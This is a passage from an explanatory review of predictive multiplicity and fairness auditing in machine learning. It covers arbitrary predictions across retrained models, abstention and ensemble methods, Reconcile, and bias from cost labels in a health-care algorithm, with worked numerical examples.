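However, the way they counted errors makes some gaps look smaller. In the random-forest results for COMPAS, false positives (17.3%) and false negatives (19.3%) add up to the total error rate of 36.6%, so both must be shares of all defendants. The usual false positive rate divides by only the number of people who did not reoffend. In the published figures, 18.0% of non-white defendants and 16.0% of white defendants were false positives. If half of the non-white defendants and 60% of the white defendants did not reoffend, the usual rates would be 36% and 27%, a gap of nine points instead of two. The claim that COMPAS is close to fair may therefore not hold under the usual definition.

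Judging a training method also differs from judging a model in use. A court that deploys the model with the five-point gap imposes that gap on defendants, even if it arose by chance. Knowing whether the gap arose by chance mainly helps in choosing a remedy, since averaging several models should shrink a chance gap but will leave a recurring one in place.

### Letting the models abstain

Cooper and colleagues' own remedy is a majority vote that gives no prediction when the models disagree too much:

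1. Train 101 models on resampled data.
2. For each new person, count the votes and calculate self-consistency.
3. If it is at least 0.75, give the majority's prediction.
4. Otherwise abstain, and leave the decision to some other process.

With 101 models, a threshold of 0.75 requires at least 87 to agree. Because this can leave many people without a prediction, Cooper and colleagues also tested a two-stage version that replaces each of the 101 models with a majority vote of several models. These majority votes vary less than single models' predictions, so they reach the threshold more often.

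| Random forests on Old Adult | Average single model | One-stage vote | Two-stage vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error among people who get a prediction | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Women without a prediction | none | 11.2% | 2.0% |
| Men without a prediction | none | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Gap in false negatives between men and women | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |

Most of the one-stage vote's improvement comes from avoiding hard cases. It abstains on about 23% of people, and the models' error rate among them is close to 40%. If whoever decides those cases does no better than the models, the overall error is about 15%, only slightly below a single model's 17%.

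Abstaining doesn't reliably narrow gaps between groups either. On the New York mortgage data, the one-stage vote cut false negatives from 10.1% to 3.3% for Hispanic or Latino applicants and from 9.4% to 2.2% for everyone else, but the gap between the two groups grew from 0.7 to 1.1 points. With the two-stage vote, the gap was 2.2 points.

Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues (2023) object in *An Epistemic and Aleatoric Decomposition of Arbitrariness* that abstaining only moves the arbitrariness somewhere else. In the Old Adult dataset, men would have to rely far more often than women on whatever process decides the cases where the model abstains. Cooper and colleagues accept this but argue that uneven abstention is better than giving one group more arbitrary and less accurate predictions. Their argument is convincing only if the process that decides those cases is good.

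Arif Khan and colleagues also point out that votes can split for two different reasons. They give an example of three loan applicants scored by three equally accurate models, with approval at 0.5:

| Applicant | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Reason for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | none |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.90 | the models estimate very different risks |
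| Third | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | all the models are unsure |

The second and third applicants have the same self-consistency but need different remedies. In Arif Khan and colleagues' experiments, more training data reduced disagreement of the second applicant's kind but not the third's. The third applicant might benefit more from a better source of information, such as a rent history. Groups also differed much more in the models' uncertainty than in how far the models' estimates diverged.

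A newer method, described in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate, 2026), uses more information than the vote count to decide which cases need human review. It first calculates the margin, which is how far the models' combined score is from the threshold. It then slightly alters each model's internal representation of the case and measures how much its prediction changes. A person reviews the case if the margin is small or the predictions are unstable. Compared with checking a single model this way, using an ensemble let far fewer errors through unreviewed and sent only moderately more cases to review. A fairly small ensemble's choices were also close to those of the full set of models.

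### When a fairness correction increases disagreement

In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) found that correcting models for a gap between groups can increase disagreement between them, even though fewer models satisfy the extra requirement.

In an invented example, a college predicts whether applicants will pass a course by setting a minimum test score of 40, 50 or 60. The table shows how many applicants at each level would actually pass or fail.

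| Test score | Group A: pass / fail | Group B: pass / fail |
|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 5 / 25 | 5 / 25 |
| 40–49 | 5 / 15 | 10 / 10 |
| 50–59 | 15 / 5 | 10 / 10 |
| 60 or more | 25 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

A minimum of 50 is the most accurate choice, with 50 errors among the 200 applicants. But it admits 80% of the applicants in group A who would pass and only 70% of those in group B. It also admits 20% of those in group A who would fail and 30% of those in group B. Long and colleagues summarise such gaps in a single number, where TPR is the share of true positives that a model identifies and FPR is the false positive rate:

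$$\text{mean equalised odds gap}=\tfrac12\big(|\mathrm{TPR}_A-\mathrm{TPR}_B|+|\mathrm{FPR}_A-\mathrm{FPR}_B|\big)$$

A minimum score of 50 gives a gap of 0.1. Minimums of 40 and 60 each give a gap of zero and result in 60 errors. If the college requires a gap below 0.05, it must give up 50, its single best option, and choose between 40 and 60, which are equally accurate. The 80 applicants who scored between 40 and 59 are admitted if the minimum is 40 and rejected if it is 60.

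These two options lead to different mistakes. A minimum of 40 admits 50 people who would fail, and a minimum of 60 rejects 50 who would pass. A college that knew which mistake was worse could choose sensibly, but if an automatic correction picks one, the choice may depend on the random seed.

Long and colleagues trained ten models that differed only in their random seed, then applied several standard corrections to each. In one experiment on predicting students' performance, the models mostly agreed before correction. Afterward, about half of the students still got consistent predictions, but for 20% the prediction was comparable to a coin toss.

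This problem was not visible in the group figures. On data from Brazil's college entrance exam, correction cut the equalised odds gap between racial groups from 0.28 to 0.04, while accuracy fell only from 67% to 66%. With two of the methods, the models' scores became more consistent for half the students and much less consistent for the other half. A third method produced models that agreed on 90% of students, so the problem is not inevitable.

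The four straight-line loan classifiers had no group disparity when each block contained the same proportions of blue and green people, yet every applicant's prediction depended on which classifier was used. Long and colleagues prove that, on any data, models can be equally accurate for each group and still disagree this much, if there are enough imperfect models and they can be of any kind.

Long and colleagues' remedy is to average the scores of several corrected models. They prove that two such averages, each over $m$ independently trained models, rarely differ much for any one person:

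$$P(\text{scores differ by at least }\nu)\le 4e^{-\nu^2m/2}$$

This guarantee is weak for realistic numbers of models. The formula requires nearly 900 models in each average to keep the chance of a difference of 0.1 below 5%. In practice, averaging needed only 30 models on the Brazilian data and 17 on a US high-school dataset to bring the variation in scores back to its level before correction.

The averaged models also kept their small group gaps in these tests, but two models can each stay within a limit on the gap while their average exceeds it. In the college example, averaging the minimums of 40 and 60 would give 50, which the college had ruled out. A developer who averages corrected models therefore has to measure the gap again.

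### Ensembles that help one group more than another

Averaging models' predictions can itself create a gap between groups, even when nobody has corrected the models. In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 1,000 neural networks on face photographs and chest X-rays. They combined networks that differed only in seed into ensembles of ten, and compared each ensemble with its average member.

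The effect was clearest in classifying people in photographs as younger or older than 40. The ensemble was 2.2 points more accurate, but the gap between men and women in the rate of positive predictions also grew by 2.2 points. The ensemble correctly identified a larger share of the positive cases among men, but not among women. The changes were much smaller on chest X-rays, and in some of the other tasks the ensemble was slightly fairer than its members.

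Schweighofer and colleagues attribute these differences to how much the members disagree within each group. If $p_n$ is the probability that member $n$ gives to the correct answer for one photograph, diversity is

$$\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}p_n\Big)-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p_n.$$

Two members that both give the correct answer a probability of 0.7 have zero diversity, so combining them changes nothing. If one gives 0.9 and the other 0.5, the average is still 0.7, but the diversity is about 0.04. Averaging then reduces the loss from the worse prediction. A group with more of this diversity can gain more from an ensemble.

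To test the explanation, Schweighofer and colleagues built a task with pictures of clothes in which each input joined two images. For one group the two images were identical, and for the other they were different pictures of the same kind of garment. Networks could learn to rely on different images only in the second group, and only that group benefited from the ensemble. When they replaced the second image with noise and gradually made it more informative, the diversity and the gap grew together.

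Differences between groups in the diversity of their predictions also help explain why averaging seemed to promote fairness in Cooper and colleagues' work. In Old Adult, men had less consistent predictions and a higher error rate than women, so they had more to gain from averaging, and the gap in false negatives narrowed. When the group that already does better has the more diverse predictions, averaging widens the gap. An auditor can check for this before combining models by measuring disagreement within each group.

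Schweighofer and colleagues reduced the gap by setting a separate decision threshold for each group, and the ensemble kept its higher accuracy. Giving some ensemble members more weight than others did not reliably reduce it. Separate thresholds require the developer to know each person's group at the time of the decision, and two people with the same score can get different outcomes if they are in different groups.

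### The order of the training data

Bootstrapping changes which records are used to train a model, but a new random seed can change the gap between groups even when the records stay the same. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, traced most of this variation to the order in which a network processes its training data.

Two experiments trained small networks on census data for 300 passes, shuffling the records before each pass, and tracked the gap in error rates between men and women. In the first, 50 networks started from different weights but used the same sequence of shuffles. Their gaps rose and fell almost in unison, with an average correlation of 0.94. In the second, the networks started from the same weights but used different shuffles, and the correlation was only 0.04.

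The gap between groups in a network's predictions depends heavily on the last records the network saw, because each batch pushes it slightly towards the people in that batch. The effect is strongest for small groups. High-earning women were the smallest group in the income data, and the share of them whose predictions changed between training passes was almost twice that of any other group. Ganesh and colleagues could shift accuracy between groups by choosing the order of the records in one final training pass, with little effect on overall accuracy. A developer could use this to narrow a gap, or to widen it without being noticed by anyone who checks only overall accuracy.

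This suggests that an auditor can estimate the variation by training one network instead of 50 and measuring its gap after each of the last 50 passes through the data. In Ganesh and colleagues' tests, the gaps from a single run had nearly the same distribution as the gaps from 200 separate runs. The method is less useful for a model trained with only one pass through its data, and it cannot show how the gap would change with a different sample of people.

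Large speech models seem to behave similarly. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, all six versions of the model started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Removing dropout left 78% of the variation between seeds in the main fairness measure. Data order is the most likely cause of that remaining variation, although the experiment did not rule out small differences in how the hardware added up numbers.

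### One model on different hardware

Even a finished model can give different answers on different computers, because chips and software settings differ in how they round numbers during calculations. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) measured whether these rounding differences could change the result of a fairness audit.

Switching a 4-billion-parameter language model to a common, faster form of arithmetic changed 41 of 204,204 decisions on one graphics chip and 39 on another. The changed decisions were all close to the threshold, and only some of them were for the same people on both chips. The switch did not alter the conclusion of any planned, unweighted audit test.

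Compressing a model to make it cheaper to run had larger effects. Zhang and Chu had a model with 24 billion parameters classify people as employed or not from census records. The original model classified 45% of people as employed, and a version compressed to 8-bit numbers classified 54% as employed. The gap between men and women in that rate fell from 5.7 to 4.2 points, so the compressed model passed a test with a limit of five points that the original had failed. It passed mainly because it classified more people as employed. When Zhang and Chu moved the threshold so that both versions classified the same number of people as employed, the compressed model's gap was 5.4 points and it failed too.

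At the planned thresholds, rounding and compression reversed a pass or fail only where the verdict was already uncertain because the gap's margin of error included the limit. Zhang and Chu recommend that auditors list the hardware and precision settings in advance, score everyone at least twice under each, and report the range of every gap separately from its margin of error. For most audits, rounding and compression are a smaller concern than retraining, but an auditor should at least test the compressed model if that is the version that will be used on people.

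### How many models an auditor needs

The number of models needed depends on what the auditor wants to know. *Is My Prediction Arbitrary?* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, cites a standard recommendation of 50 to 200 resamples for estimating one person's self-consistency. With 101 models, the estimated share that would approve a borderline applicant has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an even split from a firm prediction, but not a 55% chance of approval from a 60% chance.

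Fewer models may be enough to estimate an average gap between groups. If the gap varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, as on COMPAS, about 15 models will usually estimate the average to within one point, and more than 50 are needed to get within half a point.

More models cannot make up for too few test subjects, however. When every model faces the same test group, the uncertainty in the average gap $\bar g$ over $n$ models is roughly

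$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar g)\approx\frac{\sigma_{\text{train}}^2}{n}+\sigma_{\text{test}}^2,$$

where $\sigma_{\text{train}}$ is the standard deviation between training runs and $\sigma_{\text{test}}$ reflects the choice of people in the test group. If these are 2 and 1.5 points, one model gives a standard error of 2.5 points and 25 models give about 1.55. No number of models can bring it below 1.5.

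In the speech experiment, enlarging the accent test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the usual margin of error nine times narrower but barely changed the variation between seeds.

Comparing two systems is harder because both vary. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so it should exceed $1.96\sqrt2\,\sigma\approx2.77\sigma$ before anyone treats it as evidence that the systems differ. For the speech data, disparity was measured as the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups, divided by the overall error rate. The threshold for ethnicity on this measure was 0.30, so if both systems had an overall error rate of 10%, their gaps would have to differ by more than three percentage points. This threshold is uncertain because it comes from only six seeds.

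Showing that two methods are equally good takes still more evidence, because failing to find a difference between a few runs proves very little. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, require the whole confidence interval for the difference to fit inside a margin chosen in advance. In their accuracy example, two runs per method had about a 3% chance of passing this test. Even if the methods were identical, each would need 12 runs for an 80% chance. The same logic applies to a developer's claim that a new model is no less fair than the old one.

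To tell a stable disparity from noise, an auditor should first choose the groups and the measure, then retrain the model on resampled data with new seeds and record each gap with its sign. Absolute values would hide that some models favour one group and some the other. If the average gap is clearly different from zero after including both kinds of uncertainty, the training method tends to produce it. If the gaps scatter around zero, the method doesn't consistently favour either group, but the auditor should still check the deployed model on a large test group. A gap that recurs in every run can also come from biased records, which resampling copies into every training set.

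Retraining has to include the part of the system that might vary. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a vendor's early-warning system for students, with a correction applied to its predictions. The false positive rate was 43.8% for domestic students and 77.3% for international students with each of 20 seeds. The seeds seem to have affected only the correction and not the vendor's model, so the identical results don't show whether a retrained model would have the same gap. The gap was real for the students this model scored, however, and even after the correction, most international students who were not at risk were falsely flagged.

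## Using disagreement to find errors that could have been avoided

Retraining can show that a gap between groups recurs, but not whether a better model would remove it. Some mistakes are unavoidable given the facts the model has. If two defendants have identical records and only one of them reoffends, a model that gives both the same prediction has to be wrong about one of them. Other mistakes happen because the developer had too little data or picked the wrong model. *Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Ali, Lahoti and Gummadi, 2021) proposes using disagreement between models to tell avoidable mistakes from unavoidable ones, and correcting disparities only in the avoidable ones.

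### Equalising only the avoidable errors

A standard fairness correction equalises an error rate, such as the false positive rate, across groups. Ali and colleagues object that this treats all mistakes alike. They distinguish aleatoric errors, which come from randomness in the outcomes, from epistemic errors, which come from not knowing the best model. More data or a more flexible model can reduce epistemic errors but not aleatoric ones.

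Comparing the predictions of competing models separates epistemic errors from aleatoric ones in practice. A mistake about a person counts as epistemic if the models disagree about that person, and as aleatoric if they all make the same mistake. A correction should then equalise error rates only among the people on whom the models disagree.

One example has two groups and two classifiers, each 80% accurate. The first classifier's false positive rate is 32 percentage points higher for one group than for the other, and the second's is 25 points lower for that group. The classifiers disagree on 29% of people.

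Because the classifiers are equally accurate, each must be wrong about half of the people they disagree about, or 14.5% of everyone. Each classifier has a 20% error rate, so both are wrong about the remaining 5.5%. By Ali and colleagues' rule, nearly three-quarters of each classifier's mistakes are therefore epistemic.

A standard correction for false positives reduced accuracy in this example to 68%, because it denied the positive outcome to many people who clearly qualified for it. Ali and colleagues would instead pick one of the two classifiers at random for each decision. If they use the first with probability $w$, the expected gap is

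$$32w-25(1-w),$$

which is zero when $w=25/57$, or about 44%. Expected accuracy stays at 80%, and nobody's outcome changes if the classifiers agree about them. (The actual method balances the gap among disputed people only, but the arithmetic is the same.)

### Finding the disputed people

Marx and colleagues' integer programs find the models that disagree most exactly, but they are slow and work only for linear models. Ali and colleagues replaced them with convex problems, which standard software can solve quickly because a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall.

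Their faster search looks for an accurate model while limiting how much it agrees with the best one:

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\;d(x_i)\,d_{\text{best}}(x_i)\big)\le\gamma$$

Here $d(x_i)$ is person $i$'s distance from the new model's decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. $d_{\text{best}}(x_i)$ is the same distance for the best model. If the distances are 2 and 3, both models make the same prediction and the person adds 6 to the sum. The person adds nothing if the distances are 2 and −3, because the models disagree. Lowering $\gamma$ therefore pushes the new model to change more predictions. Ali and colleagues trained 1,000 models with different values of $\gamma$ and kept those that were nearly as accurate as the best model.

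A more thorough search trains one model for each person in the training data and requires it to reverse that person's prediction. On artificial data, each of the new searches took five minutes. One exact search took eight and a half hours and the other took more than 13 days, and they found only slightly more disagreement.

The last step is to choose how often to use each model. If $e_g(h)$ is the error rate of model $h$ among disputed members of group $g$, the method picks probabilities $w_h$ that add up to 1 and minimise

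$$\Big|\sum_h w_h\big(e_1(h)-e_0(h)\big)\Big|.$$

The sum is a weighted average of the models' gaps, so it can reach zero only if some models favour one group and some favour the other. If they all favour the same group, the method can do no better than always using the model with the smallest gap.

### Results on court and police records

Ali and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with two large clusters of people and four small ones, where a lack of data should matter most. The most accurate model had a 46-point gap in false positive rates among disputed people. Choosing among models at random removed this gap and kept accuracy at 89%, while a standard correction reduced accuracy to 77%. The method still identified the small clusters as disputed when the researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels.

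The results for 5,287 defendants in the COMPAS records were more mixed. The table shows results from the more thorough search. A positive gap means the model wrongly predicted reoffending more often for African American defendants than for white ones.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap, all defendants | Gap, disputed | Gap, agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate model | 66% | 19 points | 11 points | 24 points |
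| Standard correction | 66% | −2 points | −34 points | 24 points |
| Random choice among models | 66% | 14 points | 1 point | 24 points |

The standard correction looks fair overall only because a large gap against white defendants in the disputed cases offsets a large gap against African Americans in the agreed ones. Choosing at random in the disputed cases nearly eliminated the gap there without reducing accuracy, but it left the 24-point gap in the agreed cases unchanged. A court would have to accept that this remaining gap is unavoidable before calling the result fair.

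Other tests went less well. On the same records, the faster search turned a disputed gap of 8 points against white defendants into one of 8 points against African Americans. On records of New York police stops, where the task was to predict whether officers would find a weapon, the more thorough version cut the disputed gap only from 25 to 18 points, and accuracy fell from 75% to 73%.

### Agreement does not make an error unavoidable

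The approach assumes, as Ali and colleagues state, that the competing models are flexible enough for the data. An invented example shows what happens when they aren't. Of 100 loan applicants, 10 have never had a loan, 40 have had one or two, and 50 have had more. Everyone in the first and last groups repays, and everyone in the middle group defaults. A bank considers only rules that approve applicants above some minimum number of past loans. The best such rule requires at least three and is wrong about the 10 first-time borrowers. Every rule that comes close to its accuracy also rejects them, so their rejections count as aleatoric, even though a rule that approved both the first and last groups would make no mistakes.

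The COMPAS results came from linear models, which have a similar limitation. The 24-point gap might reflect randomness in who reoffends, a pattern that linear models cannot represent, or biased arrest records. The models' agreement does not distinguish between these explanations.

Flexible models can also agree while making avoidable mistakes. Eaton and colleagues prove this for stacking, which trains several models and then fits a formula that combines their predictions. Let $\bar R_k$ be the expected squared error when a developer stacks $k$ models. If two developers do this independently, the expected squared difference between their predictions is at most

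$$4(\bar R_k-\bar R_{2k}).$$

Suppose going from 50 to 100 models lowers the error from 0.200 to 0.199. Two stacks of 50 then have an expected squared difference of at most 0.004, so their predictions typically differ by about six percentage points or less. But each stack's error is still about 0.2. Eaton and colleagues describe an extreme case in which nearly all available models are useless and a rare one is perfect. Developers who stack too few models to include the perfect one will agree closely, even though all of their errors are avoidable.

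The rule can also fail in the other direction, because models can disagree about pure noise. Good models should disagree in the evenly split region of Frohnapfel and colleagues' artificial data, for example. Ali and colleagues accept that some of the errors that models disagree on are aleatoric.

As with ambiguity, the size of the disputed group depends on the search. On COMPAS, the faster search put 12% of defendants in it and the more thorough one put 50%, at the same tolerance. A mistake about one of the additional 38% would count as avoidable only if the developer ran the more thorough search. I would start looking for avoidable errors among the disputed cases, but I would not assume the agreed cases are free of them.

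### Correcting the model that is further off

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, introduced Reconcile, the procedure mentioned earlier that uses outcomes to settle disagreements between two models. It works on predicted probabilities. Nobody can observe one defendant's probability of rearrest, because the police either rearrest that person or don't, so the procedure checks the models on groups:

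1. Find everyone whose two probabilities differ by more than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. Stop if they make up less than a chosen share $\alpha$ of the population.
2. Split them into people to whom the first model gives the higher probability and people to whom the second does.
3. In each group, compare both models' average predictions with the observed rate.
4. Find the model and group for which the squared gap, multiplied by the group's share of the population, is largest. Shift all of that model's predictions for the group by the gap.
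5. Return to step 1.

The split in step 2 prevents differences from cancelling out. Within each group, the same model's prediction is always higher by more than $\varepsilon$, so the models' average predictions also differ by more than $\varepsilon$. At least one of those averages must therefore be wrong by more than $\varepsilon/2$.

Suppose two models disagree by more than 10 percentage points about 300 of 1,000 defendants. For simplicity, each model gives the same probability to everyone in a group.

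| Group | People | Model 1 | Model 2 | Observed rearrest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 30% | 50% | 45% |
| B | 100 | 60% | 40% | 52% |

Model 1 is 15 points too low for group A, which is a fifth of the population, so its value in step 4 is $0.2\times0.15^2=0.0045$. The next largest value is model 2's for group B, at $0.1\times0.12^2=0.00144$. Reconcile therefore raises model 1's prediction for group A to 45%. The models are now 5 points apart there, which is within the tolerance. In the second round, Reconcile raises model 2's prediction for group B to 52%, leaving the models 8 points apart there, and then stops.

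### Why squared error must fall

The squared error of a prediction $f$ is $(f-y)^2$, where the outcome $y$ is 1 for a rearrest and 0 otherwise. Before the correction, model 1's average squared error in group A is

$$0.45\times(1-0.30)^2+0.55\times(0-0.30)^2=0.27.$$

Afterwards the error is $0.45\times0.55^2+0.55\times0.45^2=0.2475$. It falls by 0.0225, the square of the 15-point gap. Since group A is a fifth of the population, the model's overall error falls by 0.0045.

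The same happens when predictions vary within a group. Let $\Delta$ be the average of $y-f$ in the group, and add $\Delta$ to every prediction. The average reduction in squared error is

$$\text{avg}\big[(f-y)^2-(f+\Delta-y)^2\big]=2\Delta\cdot\text{avg}(y-f)-\Delta^2=2\Delta^2-\Delta^2=\Delta^2.$$

A square is never negative, and predictions outside the group don't change, so every correction makes the model more accurate on the data used. Squared error also can't fall below zero, which limits the number of corrections. If the models start with squared errors $B_1$ and $B_2$, Roth and colleagues prove that Reconcile stops within

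$$\frac{16\,(B_1+B_2)}{\alpha\varepsilon^2}$$

rounds. For the improvement to carry over to new people, the developer needs enough data that neither model was trained on. The amount rises steeply as $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$ get smaller but does not depend on how complex the models are.

So if two equally accurate models give many people substantially different probabilities, a more accurate model must exist. Marx and colleagues could still find many competing models because they considered only linear ones, and the more accurate model does not have to be linear.

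The result supports part of Ali and colleagues' proposal. Suppose one model gives each member of a group a 30% probability of reoffending, another gives 70%, and half of the group reoffends. Reconcile moves both models to 50%, correcting their unjustified confidence, which was an avoidable error. But if nothing in the records distinguishes the people who reoffend, any yes-or-no prediction for this group will still be wrong about half the time.

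### What remains after the models agree

Similar probabilities can still lead to different decisions. In the worked example, model 1 ends at 45% for group A and model 2 at 50%. If a court treats 50% or more as high risk, the models still disagree about all 200 people in that group. *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (Du, Ngo and Wu, 2024) illustrates a related problem with eight patients whose predicted probabilities agree after Reconcile but whose choice of treatment is still unsettled. The paper extends the procedure so that the models agree on the best action as well as on the probability.

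Reconcile can also leave the models disagreeing about some people. Roth and colleagues imagine a man named Kasey who is in the last 1% and takes little comfort from the models' agreement about everyone else. They suggest that because such cases are rare, it is practical for an institution to send them to a panel of experts or give each person the more favourable prediction. The lenient rule that Singh and Castillo proposed for prisoners would then have smaller drawbacks, because it would apply to far fewer people.

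Agreement doesn't establish that a probability is true. Roth and colleagues compare a world where every day has a 50% chance of rain with one where God decided in advance, at random, which days would be wet. Weather records would look the same in both. In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) therefore distinguish estimating a single person's probability from the problem that arises when statistical methods make predictions for many people.

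Outsiders can also use the procedure to challenge a model. Roth and colleagues propose that a developer set aside one fixed dataset for testing these challenges. A critic submits a competing model, and if the developer's model has a larger error on this data in a disputed group, the developer has to correct it. Each successful challenge lowers the model's squared error, so only a limited number can succeed, and the developer can reuse the same dataset for many challenges.

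### Tests on real data

In *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, Behzad and colleagues ran Reconcile on 4,517 pairs of models from five datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records. The models in each pair had similar accuracy but differed by more than 20 points on at least 5% of people. Reconcile always finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limit averaged about 2,800. It removed nearly all the disagreement and tended to lower squared error on people whose data had not been used in the corrections.

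Behzad and colleagues also tested whether Reconcile protects minorities. They replaced one model's predictions for a racial minority with random numbers, then reconciled that model with an intact one. Afterwards, the damaged model was almost as accurate for the minority as the intact model.

This is encouraging, but random numbers are an easy fault to detect because they conflict with almost any sensible model. The accompanying theorem adds little assurance because it covers only groups whose share of the population is at least $\sqrt{4\varepsilon+3\alpha}$. At the experiments' settings of $\varepsilon=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.05$, that share is about 97%. To cover a minority of 20%, the tolerance $\varepsilon$ would have to be below 0.01.

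With more than two models, the result depends on the order of corrections. On COMPAS, reconciling the same models in a different order changed a measure of their remaining disagreement by more than 0.1. A defendant's predicted probability could therefore still depend on which order the developer happened to choose.

In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin made the order of corrections matter less by starting with the pairs of models that disagree most. They worked with 25 models at a time, and shifted the worse model in each pair partly towards the observed outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25. They kept a correction only if it lowered squared error in the group where the two models disagreed.

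On COMPAS, this made differences of more than five points between models 99.8% less frequent. Accuracy fell by 0.7%, and a measure of error among similar people improved by only 2.1%. Removing nearly all of the disagreement left nearly all of the error, as one would expect if the models mostly made the same mistakes.

Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciling models does not correct a bias the models share, and propose two additions. The first, local patching, compares each model's predictions for the five people most similar to the person being assessed with those five people's actual outcomes. If most of the model's errors are in the same direction, the method shifts the model's prediction for the person being assessed to compensate. On COMPAS, combining local patching with reconciliation improved the error measure by 7.2% but reduced accuracy by 2.3%.

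The error measure is somewhat suspect because it rewards overconfidence. It averages the absolute difference between a prediction and similar people's outcomes. If 60% of similar people reoffend, a correct prediction of 60% has an average difference of 0.48, while a prediction of 100% has a lower average difference of 0.40. Taking a simple majority vote improved the measure by 15% on COMPAS without correcting any of the models.

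The second addition, outlier correction, changes the outcomes instead. If a person's recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, the method treats the record as an error and reverses it in the training data. This helps when the record is a random mistake. But in the CelebA photographs, if all the models had learned to associate blond hair with women, the method would relabel the blond men as dark-haired and so erase the examples that could reveal the shared stereotype.

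### When the recorded outcome is biased

Both methods assume the recorded outcomes are correct. Ali and colleagues count a prediction as an error when it differs from the recorded outcome, and Reconcile carries any bias in those outcomes into its predictions, as with the inflated arrest rates described earlier.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) documented such a bias in US health care. Hospitals and insurers used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm, which did not use race, predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more.

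The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with their later costs, diagnoses and test results. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically. Doctors considered whether to enrol their other patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

| Comparison at the same score | Black patients | White patients |
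|---|---|---|
| Average cost, median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, but it was badly biased as a measure of health. At the threshold for automatic entry, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients with the same score.

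This is because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of these patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, such as transport, work and childcare, and to discrimination and mistrust. They also cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. The patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care from Black doctors.

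To estimate the effect on admissions, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real model could be expected to achieve this much, because the simulation used health records from the year the algorithm was meant to predict.

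Comparing several models that predict cost would not have revealed the problem. Each could correctly predict that a sick Black patient would cost less than an equally sick white one, so there would be no error or disagreement to investigate.

Reconcile could even make a model worse at predicting patients' needs. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 patients are Black, and that 50% of these 200 have high needs but only 30% have high costs. Model 1 gives each of them a 30% chance of high costs. Model 2 gives them 50%, which is wrong about their costs but happens to match their needs. Reconcile would lower model 2's prediction to 30%. This would reduce its squared error measured against costs by $0.2\times0.2^2=0.008$, but increase its squared error measured against needs by the same amount.

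### Comparing models with different targets

Obermeyer and colleagues showed the effect of the cost label by training new models to predict different outcomes. All the models used the same patients and method, and none used race. One predicted total costs and another predicted how many chronic conditions would be active in the coming year. The researchers then compared the top 3% of patients according to each model, using only patients left out of training.

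| Model's target | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. Comparing cost models with each other would miss this disagreement. It also points to patients worth examining, because those ranked highly by the illness model but not by the cost model are likely to be sick and receiving little care.

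The last column shows why an auditor should not screen these models by their accuracy on a single target. The illness model is noticeably worse at finding expensive patients. A developer who kept only models with nearly the best accuracy on costs might have discarded it before making any comparison.

The right target depends on the programme's purpose. The manufacturer had a reason to predict costs because the programme was partly meant to reduce them. But Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes mainly work by preventing medical crises, and increase some costs, such as primary care. If the purpose is to help people with complex health needs, illness is the better target. The cost of emergency visits and hospital stays is another possible target, because good care might prevent both.

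Illness records can be biased too. A doctor has to see a patient to diagnose a condition, so people with poor access to care may have unrecorded illnesses. The researchers also compared test results. Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. These tests also require contact with the health system, but they depend less on a doctor's judgment. If Black patients were underdiagnosed, the real gap in health was larger than the gap in diagnoses.

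Human review did little to correct the algorithm, although it was the most popular remedy in Meyer and colleagues' survey of the public. After doctors considered the scores, 19.2% of the patients enrolled in the programme were Black. Choosing randomly among patients with similar scores, at the same enrolment rates, would have produced a share of 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

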